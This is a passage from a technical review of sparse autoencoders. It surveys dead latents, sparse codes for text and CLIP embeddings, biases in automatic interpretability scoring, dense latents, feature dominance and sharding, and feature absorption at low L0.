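Minimising the auxiliary loss turns dead latents towards (0, 1), the direction missing from the reconstruction, until some can compete for a place in the top $k$. The loss term usually has a weight of about 1/32, so it has little influence on the latents that already work. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that it eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training. An older method resets dead latents to random directions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt did this every 15,000 steps, and 11%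 of the latents in their standard autoencoder were still dead at the end.

### Sparse features of scientific abstracts

Most work on sparse autoencoders uses a language model's embeddings of single tokens. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used embeddings of whole documents, the kind that search engines compare. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which represents each abstract as 1,536 numbers. They then trained separate TopK autoencoders for the two fields, with $k$ between 16 and 128. The smallest of their three main designs has 3,072 latents and a $k$ of 16, so its average latent is active on about 0.5% of abstracts, or 1,400 astronomy papers. None of the autoencoders had dead latents at the end of training.

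To test interpretability, they showed GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated a latent most, along with some that didn't activate it, and asked it to label the latent. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the label and six other abstracts, three of which activated the latent. For each abstract, it gave its confidence that the latent was active, from −1 to 1. The median correlation between this confidence and whether the latent was active was between 0.65 and 0.71 in computer science and between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the autoencoder.

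These correlations are high, especially in astronomy, but telling three active abstracts from three inactive ones is easier than finding the active ones in the whole collection. Suppose a label fits every abstract that activates a latent and 5% of the others. In a balanced test, about 95% of the abstracts that fit the label would activate the latent. In the full collection, where only 0.5% of abstracts activate the latent, about 9% of those that fit the label would.

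The correlations were higher for smaller $k$ and smaller dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues think smaller autoencoders learn coarser features, which are easier to label. Their three main designs increase $k$ and the number of latents together, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on the same project, reports higher interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on text embeddings than for those trained on language model activations. This could be because an abstract has a clear topic, while a token's activations also have to encode grammar and whatever the model needs to predict the next word.

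O'Neill and colleagues also looked for *feature families*, each consisting of a common parent feature and several rarer children. A family might have "exoplanets" as the parent, with children for particular kinds of planet and ways of detecting them. They found the families in four steps:

1. Keep only the latents with high interpretability scores.
2. For each pair of latents, calculate how often one is active when the other is, and drop the weak links.
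3. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, and point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one.
4. Read off the families, remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families inside the larger ones.

The typical family had five to seven members. In astronomy, children were active alongside their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as alongside each other, compared with 1.2 to 3.5 times in computer science. Some of this difference comes from the method. A parent is always more common than its children, so it would overlap with them more than they overlap with each other even if all the latents were independent. Better evidence comes from giving each family a single description and testing how well it predicts when the members are active. The median correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, so many families seem to share a theme. But the method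 looks for latents that are active together, so it would miss any parent that switches off when one of its children is active.

The parent features are the densest members of their families, yet they had to pass the same interpretability test as their children. The families are therefore also a counterexample to the idea that the sparsest features are the most interpretable.

### Using the features to control a search

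A search engine can embed a query and return the papers with the most similar embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues change what a query emphasises by encoding its embedding, adjusting the value of one or more latents, and decoding the result. Because the decoder is linear, this has the same effect as adding or subtracting multiples of those latents' directions.

They tested this on 50 queries in each field. For each query, they set one active latent to zero and raised an unrelated one, then gave a language model the top ten results from before and after the change. The model had to pick, from five options, which features had gone up or down. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query to make the same change. When the new query's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, editing the latents gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting the query.

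This is stronger evidence than showing that a label predicts activations, because changing the latent had an effect that matched its label. But O'Neill and colleagues used only latents with F1 scores and correlations above 0.9, so the result is little evidence about the rest. The comparison with rewriting is also a weak test of whether a sparse dictionary is needed, because embedding the label and adding that vector to the query might work just as well. Adjusting a whole family of latents was less successful, and beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce a topic's influence.

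### Sparse codes instead of shortened embeddings

O'Neill and colleagues use the sparse code to edit an embedding, then search with the dense version. Searching with the sparse codes themselves could save a lot of computing. Comparing two embeddings of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while comparing two codes with 32 active latents each takes at most 32.

The main alternative is Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a model so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of its embedding work as an embedding on their own. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, argue that this requires expensive retraining and loses too much accuracy at short lengths. Their method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), leaves the embedding model alone and trains a TopK autoencoder on its output. As well as the reconstruction loss, it has a contrastive loss that pushes the codes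 for different inputs apart:

$$L_{cl} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i)}{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j)}$$

where $B$ is the number of inputs in a batch. Since no activation is negative, $z_i \cdot z_j$ is zero only when the two codes have no active latents in common. The loss therefore encourages different inputs to use different latents, which brings more of the dictionary into use. It also discourages two contracts from sharing a "contract" latent, so there is no guarantee that it makes latents more coherent.

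Wen and colleagues tested CSR on NV-Embed-V2, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The table gives accuracy for sorting banking questions and grouping newsgroup posts, and a measure of ranking quality for a search of financial texts:

| Embedding | Banking questions | Newsgroup posts | Financial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 4,096 numbers | 92.2 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder, 32 active | 88.1 | 58.6 | 49.2 |
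| CSR, 32 active | 91.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

CSR keeps most of the accuracy on the first two tasks but loses five points on search, where the plain autoencoder loses over 13. Wen and colleagues also report that CSR beats most shortened embeddings, but the shortened embeddings came from other models, so the comparison partly reflects the quality of NV-Embed-V2.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSRv2*, provide a fairer comparison by applying every method to the same model, e5-Mistral-7B, with the same training data. They also introduce an improved version that uses labelled data and retrains the embedding model. These are average scores over six kinds of task, on which the full embedding scores 70.0:

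| Active numbers | Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| 16 | 51.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 58.3 |

Sparse codes outperform Matryoshka embeddings at every length in the table, and the gap grows as the codes get shorter. One reason is that a Matryoshka embedding of length 2 uses the same two dimensions for every text, while a sparse code can use any two of 16,384 latents. The indices of those two latents also have to be stored, so a sparse code takes more storage than a Matryoshka embedding with the same number of active values.

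With only two latents active, more than 80% of CSR's latents were dead. Guo and colleagues reduced this to about 20%, partly by starting with 64 active latents and gradually lowering that number over the first 70% of training. On its own, this schedule greatly reduced the number of dead latents but raised the average score only from 44.2 to 45.3, so reviving latents evidently isn't enough to make them useful. Adding labelled data raised the score to 53.3, and retraining the embedding model as well raised it to 58.3.

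There is much less evidence on interpretability. Wen and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and speed. Guo and colleagues used a language model to summarise, for each latent, the ten passages from film reviews that activated it most. With 64 latents active, many latents had a coherent theme, but some responded to neutral words such as "I" and "today". With two active, each latent responded to either positive or negative sentiment, and Guo and colleagues conclude that extreme sparsity makes the code more interpretable. But the training data for classification included these reviews with their positive and negative labels, so the labels may have contributed as much to this result as the sparsity did.

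### Training CLIP to be sparse from the start

CSRv2 retrains an existing model. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead train CLIP, which matches images with text, to produce sparse embeddings from the beginning. They widen the final layer from 768 outputs to 55,296 and add a ReLU after it. They use no decoder, reconstruction loss or explicit sparsity penalty.

The sparsity comes from CLIP's ordinary training, which raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for other captions. As in CSR, the ReLU leaves no negative activations, so an image and an unrelated caption can have a similarity of zero only if they share no active features. In the main model, an average of about 365 features (0.66%) were active per input. Qin and colleagues tried TopK and an L1 penalty in small experiments, but both gave lower accuracy than ReLU alone. They suggest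 that these methods make the code too sparse before the model has learned much.

Compared with a dense CLIP model of the same type, the sparse model was slightly better at classifying images and worse at matching them with captions:

| Model | Features active | Image classification | Finding the image for a caption | Finding the caption for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75.1 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
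| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 75.1 | 41.8 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, which would hurt performance when a caption mentions several things. They also acknowledge that the wider layer adds 14% to the image network's parameters, so the gain in classification may not come from sparsity. The wider layer also takes a lot of memory, and their hardware limited its width to 55,296.

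They measured interpretability with Clarity, the average similarity between pairs of images that activate the same feature, according to the original CLIP. It measures coherence and includes images that activate the feature only weakly. On ImageNet, the score was 0.485 for the dataset as a whole, 0.519 for Prisma, a public sparse autoencoder for CLIP, and 0.549 and 0.559 for the two sparse models. The ranking was the same on a second set of images. But Prisma was trained on a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building in sparsity from the start. A feature also needs only two activating images to be scored, so a rare feature that responds to two nearly identical photographs would get an excellent score.

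Most of the sparse model's features respond to both images and text, which makes them easy to name. In earlier work that Qin and colleagues cite, most features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP responded to only one or the other. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the sparse model and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. They say these words fit the images well for most features. One feature responded to British currency, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of cities. But a label may describe a feature only at one stage of training, since the top inputs for one feature changed from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham.

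They also tested whether the features affect a model that uses them, by connecting the sparser CLIP to a language model and asking it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 images. Setting the features for the correct answer to zero and raising those for a random alternative moved the model's answers towards the alternative. This worked best with small changes to one or two features. Strongly raising more features made the model give abnormally long answers that drifted away from both subjects.

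## Comparing interpretability scores with sparsity

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, far more than people can judge, so researchers usually have language models judge them. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, for example, one model describes a feature from examples, and the feature's interpretability score is how well a model can predict its other activations from that description. With enough scores, we can check whether sparser features are easier to describe. The results so far conflict, and part of the conflict seems to come from the scoring methods.

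### How automatic scoring works

The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to sparse autoencoders in four steps:

1. Record the feature's activation on every token of 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
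2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. A plausible description can still predict poorly. GPT-4's description of one feature, "legal terms and court case references", scored only 0.19, while the description of a feature for the letter W scored 0.55.

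Other methods set the judge an easier task than predicting a number for every token:

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and some text | Predict the activation on every token |
| Detection | A description and several passages | Say which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | A description and passages with some tokens marked | Say whether the marked tokens activate the feature |
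| Intruder | Several examples that activate the feature, one that doesn't, and no description | Find the odd one out |
| Ranking | A description and three examples | Put the examples in order of activation |

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that detection and fuzzing run about 17 times as fast as simulation, and that their combined accuracy has a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. That correlation is high enough for rough comparisons, but many features must score noticeably better on one method than on the other.

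Detection and fuzzing are yes-or-no methods, so they ignore how strongly a feature responds. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a wrong one that swapped its strong and moderate responses. Ranking scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, predicting rough magnitudes did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. Zhang and Wang designed this test around the order of responses, so it favours ranking.

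Intruder scoring is the word intrusion test with a language model as the judge. It tests whether a feature is coherent and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing descriptions. But it is easy to get wrong. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) first tried their judge on 20 latents that each detect a single amino acid, which should have been easy. It found the intruder 17% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five. The judge had only 16 tokens for its answer, and with 512 its accuracy rose to 97%. Without those 20 easy cases, they might have concluded that the latents were meaningless.

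The way the examples are marked can also reveal the intruder. Each example in this test was a stretch of 33 amino acids with the active positions marked. The real examples always had a mark in the centre, so if the intruder's marks had been placed at random, a rule based only on the marks' positions would have identified it 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the intruder's marks from another real example, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20%.

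A high score doesn't show that a feature is monosemantic, because a description such as "law or cooking" can list unrelated concepts and still predict the activations perfectly. To discourage such lists, Zhang and Wang asked for descriptions of at most 15 words, but the descriptions averaged about 23 words, which was still long enough for a list.

### Strong examples and random examples

Scores depend heavily on the inputs for which the judge has to predict activations. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't", as one "stop" in 25 does, and the description is "the word stop". Among the passages that activate the feature most, every "stop" follows "don't", so the description works perfectly. Over a large random sample, the correlation between the predictions and the activations is only about 0.2, the square root of 1/25. Scoring only on strong examples therefore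 rewards descriptions that are too broad.

Jedryszek and Crook measured this effect on ten Boltz-1 latents that respond to a particular amino acid only in certain contexts, such as where it binds zinc. They calculated the score a simulator would get if it knew the amino acid but not the context. Its median score was 0.08 on random stretches of protein and 0.47 on an equal mixture of random and strongly activating stretches. By comparison, they give an average of 0.15 for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2. So a description can get a high score even if it leaves out the context that a latent depends on.

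Using only random examples causes the opposite problem. A feature that is active on 0.01% of tokens has only a 6% chance of being active anywhere in 640 random tokens, the amount of text in Cunningham and colleagues' test. A judge that always answers "inactive" will therefore usually be 100% accurate, whatever the description. Scoring by correlation doesn't solve this, because the correlation is undefined when every activation is zero.

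Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixture for this reason, and repeated their main comparison with random fragments only. The scores were much lower, though features from sparse autoencoders still scored highest, especially in the early layers. They note that random fragments probably put sparse features at a disadvantage, because they are active less often in any given fragment. Both biases depend on how rare a feature is, so either could create a false relationship between sparsity and interpretability or hide a real one.

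### Do sparser features score higher?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability of their sparse autoencoder features with that of the original coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components, using 150 features from each method. The embeddings came from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The sparse autoencoder features scored far higher in the early layers, but they were about level with independent components by layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in the final layer. The original coordinates scored no better than random directions, as we would expect if the axes are arbitrary.

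They also trained autoencoders on the layers that contain neurons in the strict sense. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In some cases, fewer than half were active enough to score.

These comparisons support searching for directions that give sparse codes, but they don't show that the sparsest features within a dictionary are the most interpretable. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues correlated each feature's interpretability score with the shape of its activation distribution. Their text gives correlations of 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but their table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Depending on which figure is right, kurtosis accounts for only about 2% or 6% of the variation in scores.

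The true relationship could be somewhat stronger. The analysis excluded the rarest features, those whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. It also pooled all the layers, although scores fell in later ones. And kurtosis can be so large for rare features that a few of them may dominate an ordinary correlation, so a rank correlation might differ. Still, choosing features from these dictionaries by kurtosis would improve their interpretability scores very little.

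Zhang and Wang also tested whether a whole autoencoder scores higher on the ranking test when it has a lower L0. They made 88 comparisons, each between autoencoders with the same design and width. Sparser autoencoders tended to score higher in 53 comparisons and lower in the other 35. Only three of the correlations were statistically significant, about as many as we would expect by chance. Most designs came in only three or six levels of sparsity, so the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a large and consistent one should have been visible.

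### Why CLIP and Boltz-1 gave opposite results

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found that latents activated by more images were *clearer*, meaning that the 20 images that activated them most were more similar to each other. They trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the final image embeddings of several CLIP models. The relationship was weak unless they put the image counts on a logarithmic scale. They write that their finding contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. Lim and colleagues had the same impression from looking through their own CLIP latents.

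Jedryszek and Crook first sampled Boltz-1 latents from a high-frequency band, where they say "almost no latent is crisply interpretable", though they give no figures. They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. Only 17 of these 141 latents passed, meaning the judge found the intruder at least half the time. So low frequency did not guarantee interpretability in Boltz-1 either.

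The two studies used different measures, and each measure is biased towards the result its study found. The CLIP study included only latents with at least 20 activating images. The clarity of a latent with exactly 20 depended on all of them, including the weakest, while that of a latent with 2,000 depended only on the strongest 1%. This favours latents that activate on more images, because weak responses are often less coherent than strong ones, as Trifonov and colleagues found for sentence embeddings.

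The Boltz-1 test drew its examples from nearly the full range of activations, which removes that advantage, but its judge relied mostly on which amino acids were marked. A simple rule based on the marked amino acids found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, against 34.3% for the judge. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other examples, the judge was right only 15.3% of the time. This puts very common latents at a disadvantage, because even leucine, the most common amino acid, makes up only about a tenth of protein sequences. A latent that is active on a third of all positions therefore can't be detecting a single amino acid, and it could fail the test even if it detected helices perfectly.

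The studies also covered very different activation frequencies. The CLIP autoencoders kept 64 of 30,000 latents active per image (about 0.2%), while the Boltz-1 autoencoder kept 256 of 2,048 active (12.5%). A latent that is common for CLIP may therefore activate less often than one that is uncommon for Boltz-1. Both results could be right if interpretability rises as latents go from extremely rare to fairly common, then falls for the densest ones.

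But frequency can't matter very much over the middle of that range. Jedryszek and Crook count a Boltz-1 latent as firing when it reaches 60% of its maximum. By that measure, the latents that passed include one that fires on about 0.01% of positions and detects a particular histidine in enzymes called kinases, and one that fires on about 5% and detects proline.

The kind of data could also matter, since images and proteins are so different, but neither study can separate its effect from those of the other differences. The difference in measures seems the best explanation to test first because it is easy to check. Researchers could score the same CLIP latents on random activating images instead of the top 20 and see whether common latents still score higher.

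### What dense latents do

Some dense latents have a clear function that automatic scoring would miss. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers first tested whether these latents come from the embeddings or from a fault in training. They removed the directions of all the dense latents from the embeddings and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the density seems to come from the embeddings.

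Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for the positive values of a quantity and one for the negative values. Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens had a near-exact opposite. Describing only one latent in a pair would leave out either the positive or the negative values.

The researchers found six kinds of dense latent:

- **Position latents** track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
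- **Context-binding latents** track a topic within one text, but the topic changes from text to text.
- **Nullspace latents** have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them adjust how confident the model is.
- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- **Meaningful-word latents** distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
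- **PCA latents** reconstruct the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and have no obvious meaning.

Alphabet latents are examples of features that are easy to describe by their effects but hard to describe by their inputs. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens whose probability it changes most, 98 start with R. To describe this latent from only the text that activates it, a model would have to notice that the next word might start with R. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may explain the low scores in later layers, where features are often best explained by their effect on the output.

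Context-binding latents affect what the model writes, but no fixed topic describes them, so a low interpretability score would be fair. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's embeddings towards one latent or the other and asked a judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

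The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so we can't tell from density alone whether a latent is useful or a failure of the autoencoder.

### Are the most dominant features harder to describe?

Most studies give every feature equal weight when they average interpretability scores. But a latent that is active on half of all tokens will appear in half of all explanations, while another may appear once in a million tokens. Zhang and Wang therefore measure *dominance*, a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

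$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on some input, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

They examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders with about 4,000 to 131,000 latents each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input. If the activation had been spread evenly across all latents, ten would have accounted for at most about 0.25%.

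Lower L0 often went with more concentrated activation. This was true for 17 of 18 combinations of design and width in the autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, though the relationship was weaker or mixed for TopK and BatchTopK designs elsewhere. Sparsity could have this effect simply by reducing the number of active latents. If all active latents are equally strong, a latent that is always on, and is therefore the least selective, has 1% of the total activation when 100 latents are active and 10% when ten are. Zhang and Wang leave open whether greater sparsity breaks embeddings into finer concepts or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

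They sorted each autoencoder's latents by dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled 20 from each. A language model, Mistral-7B, described each latent, then used the description to rank three examples with high, medium and low activation. Random guessing would get the exact order right 16.7% of the time. Average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is highly statistically significant (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸) but small, and 35% of the autoencoders didn't show it.

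It also varied by design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested dictionaries at once, P-anneal changes the sparsity penalty during training, and Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. The differences for JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders were not significant, which Zhang and Wang suggest may be because these autoencoders weren't very sparse. The median Gated autoencoder had more latents active per input than the embedding had dimensions, so no latent could dominate much.

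The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Among autoencoders trained on artificial data with controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders had a significant deficit in the most dominant quarter, but only 3 of 15 Gated ones did. Among autoencoders for real models, at least half in every L0 group had a significant deficit, including the group with an L0 of 1,000 to 5,000. If a high L0 hid the deficit, that group shouldn't have had one.

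The direction of the difference is unclear in the language model too. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, the most dominant quarter did 2.7 points better than the rest, but in a public set of autoencoders for the same model, it did 1.4 points worse.

The way they chose examples may have introduced a bias. According to their appendix, the "high" examples are the 20 strongest not used to write the description, and the "medium" examples seem to be the next 20. For a latent active in only 80 passages, the two groups should have clearly different activations. For one active in all of the 1,600 or so passages they typically searched, both groups would come from the strongest 4% and might have almost the same activations. Dominant latents tend to be active often, so the questions about them may have been harder.

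This makes one of their robustness checks especially important. They compared dominant latents with others that were active about equally often, and the average deficit remained. It also remained when they asked for longer descriptions, and when they used two describer models and two judge models on six autoencoders. They also found it in some larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. To avoid needing a language model as a judge, they trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts. The most dominant latents were less likely to activate only within a single concept. The deficit therefore looks real on average, although 2.3 points is an uncertain estimate of its size.

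### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang also found more duplication among dominant latents. They counted two latents as redundant if the directions they use to build the embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these partners are active in different places, a pattern they call *feature sharding*. Suppose that 4% of texts mention colour. An autoencoder could use one colour latent with a density of 4%, or four latents with a density of 1% each, one each for colour in texts about clothing, cars, food and everything else. All four would add nearly the same direction to the embedding. The L0 would stay the same, since only one of the four is active at a time, and each latent would look sparser than the single colour latent. But the four would be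 harder to interpret, because each would need a longer description and someone who found the clothing latent might not realise that the model was using colour in general.

Zhang and Wang's worked example comes from an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, in which one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but both were active together only 7 times. The directions the two latents use to read the embedding are quite different, with a cosine similarity of 0.21, while the directions used to build it have a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each building direction to embeddings where neither latent was active, the effects on the model's output were very similar.

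Two latents can therefore have separate inputs and similar effects, but this may not be a failure of the autoencoder. "The" and "their" are different words that do a similar job in a sentence, and a linguist might well want a latent for each. Not all redundant latents follow this pattern. In a broader sample of pairs with similar building directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was, so the narrower latent might be a special case of the broader one.

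## Choosing how many features may be active

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing how many latents may be active at once, either by setting $k$ in TopK or by adjusting the weight of a penalty. Lowering this number, the L0, makes the average latent narrower, but it can also lead the autoencoder to switch a latent off where its concept is present, or to mix several concepts into one direction. The lowest L0 that still gives acceptable reconstructions is therefore not necessarily the best choice.

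### Absorption

Suppose that every text about dogs is also about animals. The embedding of a dog text contains an "animal" direction $a$ and a "dog" direction $d$, each with strength 1, so an autoencoder with one latent for each concept needs two activations to rebuild it. It needs only one if the "dog" latent adds both directions and the "animal" latent stays silent. *A is for Absorption* names this *feature absorption* and proves that an L1 penalty favours it. The proof takes $a$ and $d$ to be perpendicular and of length 1, and uses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption:

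| Latent | Direction for reading | Direction for building | Activation on other animals | Activation on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | $a - \delta d$ | $a$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Dog | $d$ | $d + \delta a$ | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of a dog text is $(1-\delta)a + (d + \delta a) = a + d$, which is perfect for every $\delta$. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when $\delta$ is 1 and the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. If every building direction had to have length 1, the sum would fall only to 1.41, the same reduction as for the "red triangle" direction. A limit on the number of active latents can have a similar effect, because absorption lets a latent for another concept be active instead.

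Absorption makes the "animal" latent look better on any measure of narrowness. If 10% of texts are about animals and 4% are about dogs, its density falls from 10% to 6%. Its precision for "animal" is still 1, but its recall is only 0.6. "Animals other than dogs" would describe it perfectly, but a large dictionary might have separate latents for cats, horses and dozens of other animals, each adding an exception to that description. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the latent would see animals in all of them and have no reason to suspect that it misses others.

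Absorption is often only partial when concepts vary in strength. In one of the paper's toy experiments, the latent for the general concept had an activation of 1.00 when that concept occurred alone at full strength. The activation fell to 0.22 when the specific concept was also present, and to zero once the strength of the general concept dropped to 0.75. The latent for a specific concept such as "dog" can add only a fixed proportion of the general concept "animal", so the "animal" latent supplies the rest. Milder partial absorption also occurred when the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

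### Absorption and splitting in a language model

*A is for Absorption* looks for absorption in a real model using the first letters of tokens, because the correct label is always known. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, it finds a latent that detects tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent isn't active on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a simple classifier can identify its first letter from the embedding. A latent for the word "short" is active instead.

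The building direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent does. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the letter from the "short" latent.

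They then counted the tokens where this happens, meaning that the classifier finds the right letter, all the latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent that points towards the letter affects the answer much more than the rest. Absorption was more common in sparser and wider autoencoders. It also appeared in autoencoders for two other small models, with both L1 and TopK designs. The count probably misses many cases, because it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. The method also doesn't work past layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

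*Splitting* also produces narrower latents, but it does less harm. A larger dictionary may replace one "starts with L" latent with one for capital L and another for lower-case l, as happens in one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Each has a short, accurate description, and together they still cover the concept. The paper detects splitting by training a classifier on an increasing number of latents and checking whether adding one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding the lower-case latent improves the classifier a great deal, while adding the "short" latent to the S latent would recover only one word.

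Splitting was also more common at lower L0. Across Gemma Scope, sparser autoencoders tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while denser ones tended to have letter latents with low precision and high recall. The F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

### Correlated concepts and a limit that is too low

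Absorption depends on one concept implying another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an ordinary correlation between concepts is enough to corrupt latents if L0 is too low.

A small example shows why. Suppose some texts mention snow, some mention mountains and some mention both. The two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1, and only one latent may be active. We can compare the correct pair of latents with a pair in which the "snow" latent points to (0.8, 0.6) instead:

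| Text mentions | Share of texts | Error with correct latents | Error with mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mountains only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The mixed latent gives a higher error on texts that mention only snow, but a much lower error on texts that mention both concepts, where the correct latents have to leave one out. Training to minimise the error therefore favours the mixed latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, in a simplified TopK autoencoder, a small change to the correct dictionary lowers the average error whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ concepts. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

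The researchers tested this with five artificial concepts in a 20-dimensional space. Each concept was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts perfectly. The researchers then initialized a second autoencoder at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the first concept, but none of one another. When the correlation was negative, they mixed in a negative amount of the first concept. At an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

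The negative case could be the more troublesome one in language, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter. Anyone who steered a model with this latent would unknowingly push the model away from Harry Potter.

Their proof doesn't fully explain this pattern. It implies that any two concepts competing for a place should mix positively, but in the experiments, uncorrelated concepts didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the proof leaves out bias terms. A bias can add the average amount of a missing concept to every reconstruction, so a latent helps only by supplying the part correlated with its own concept.

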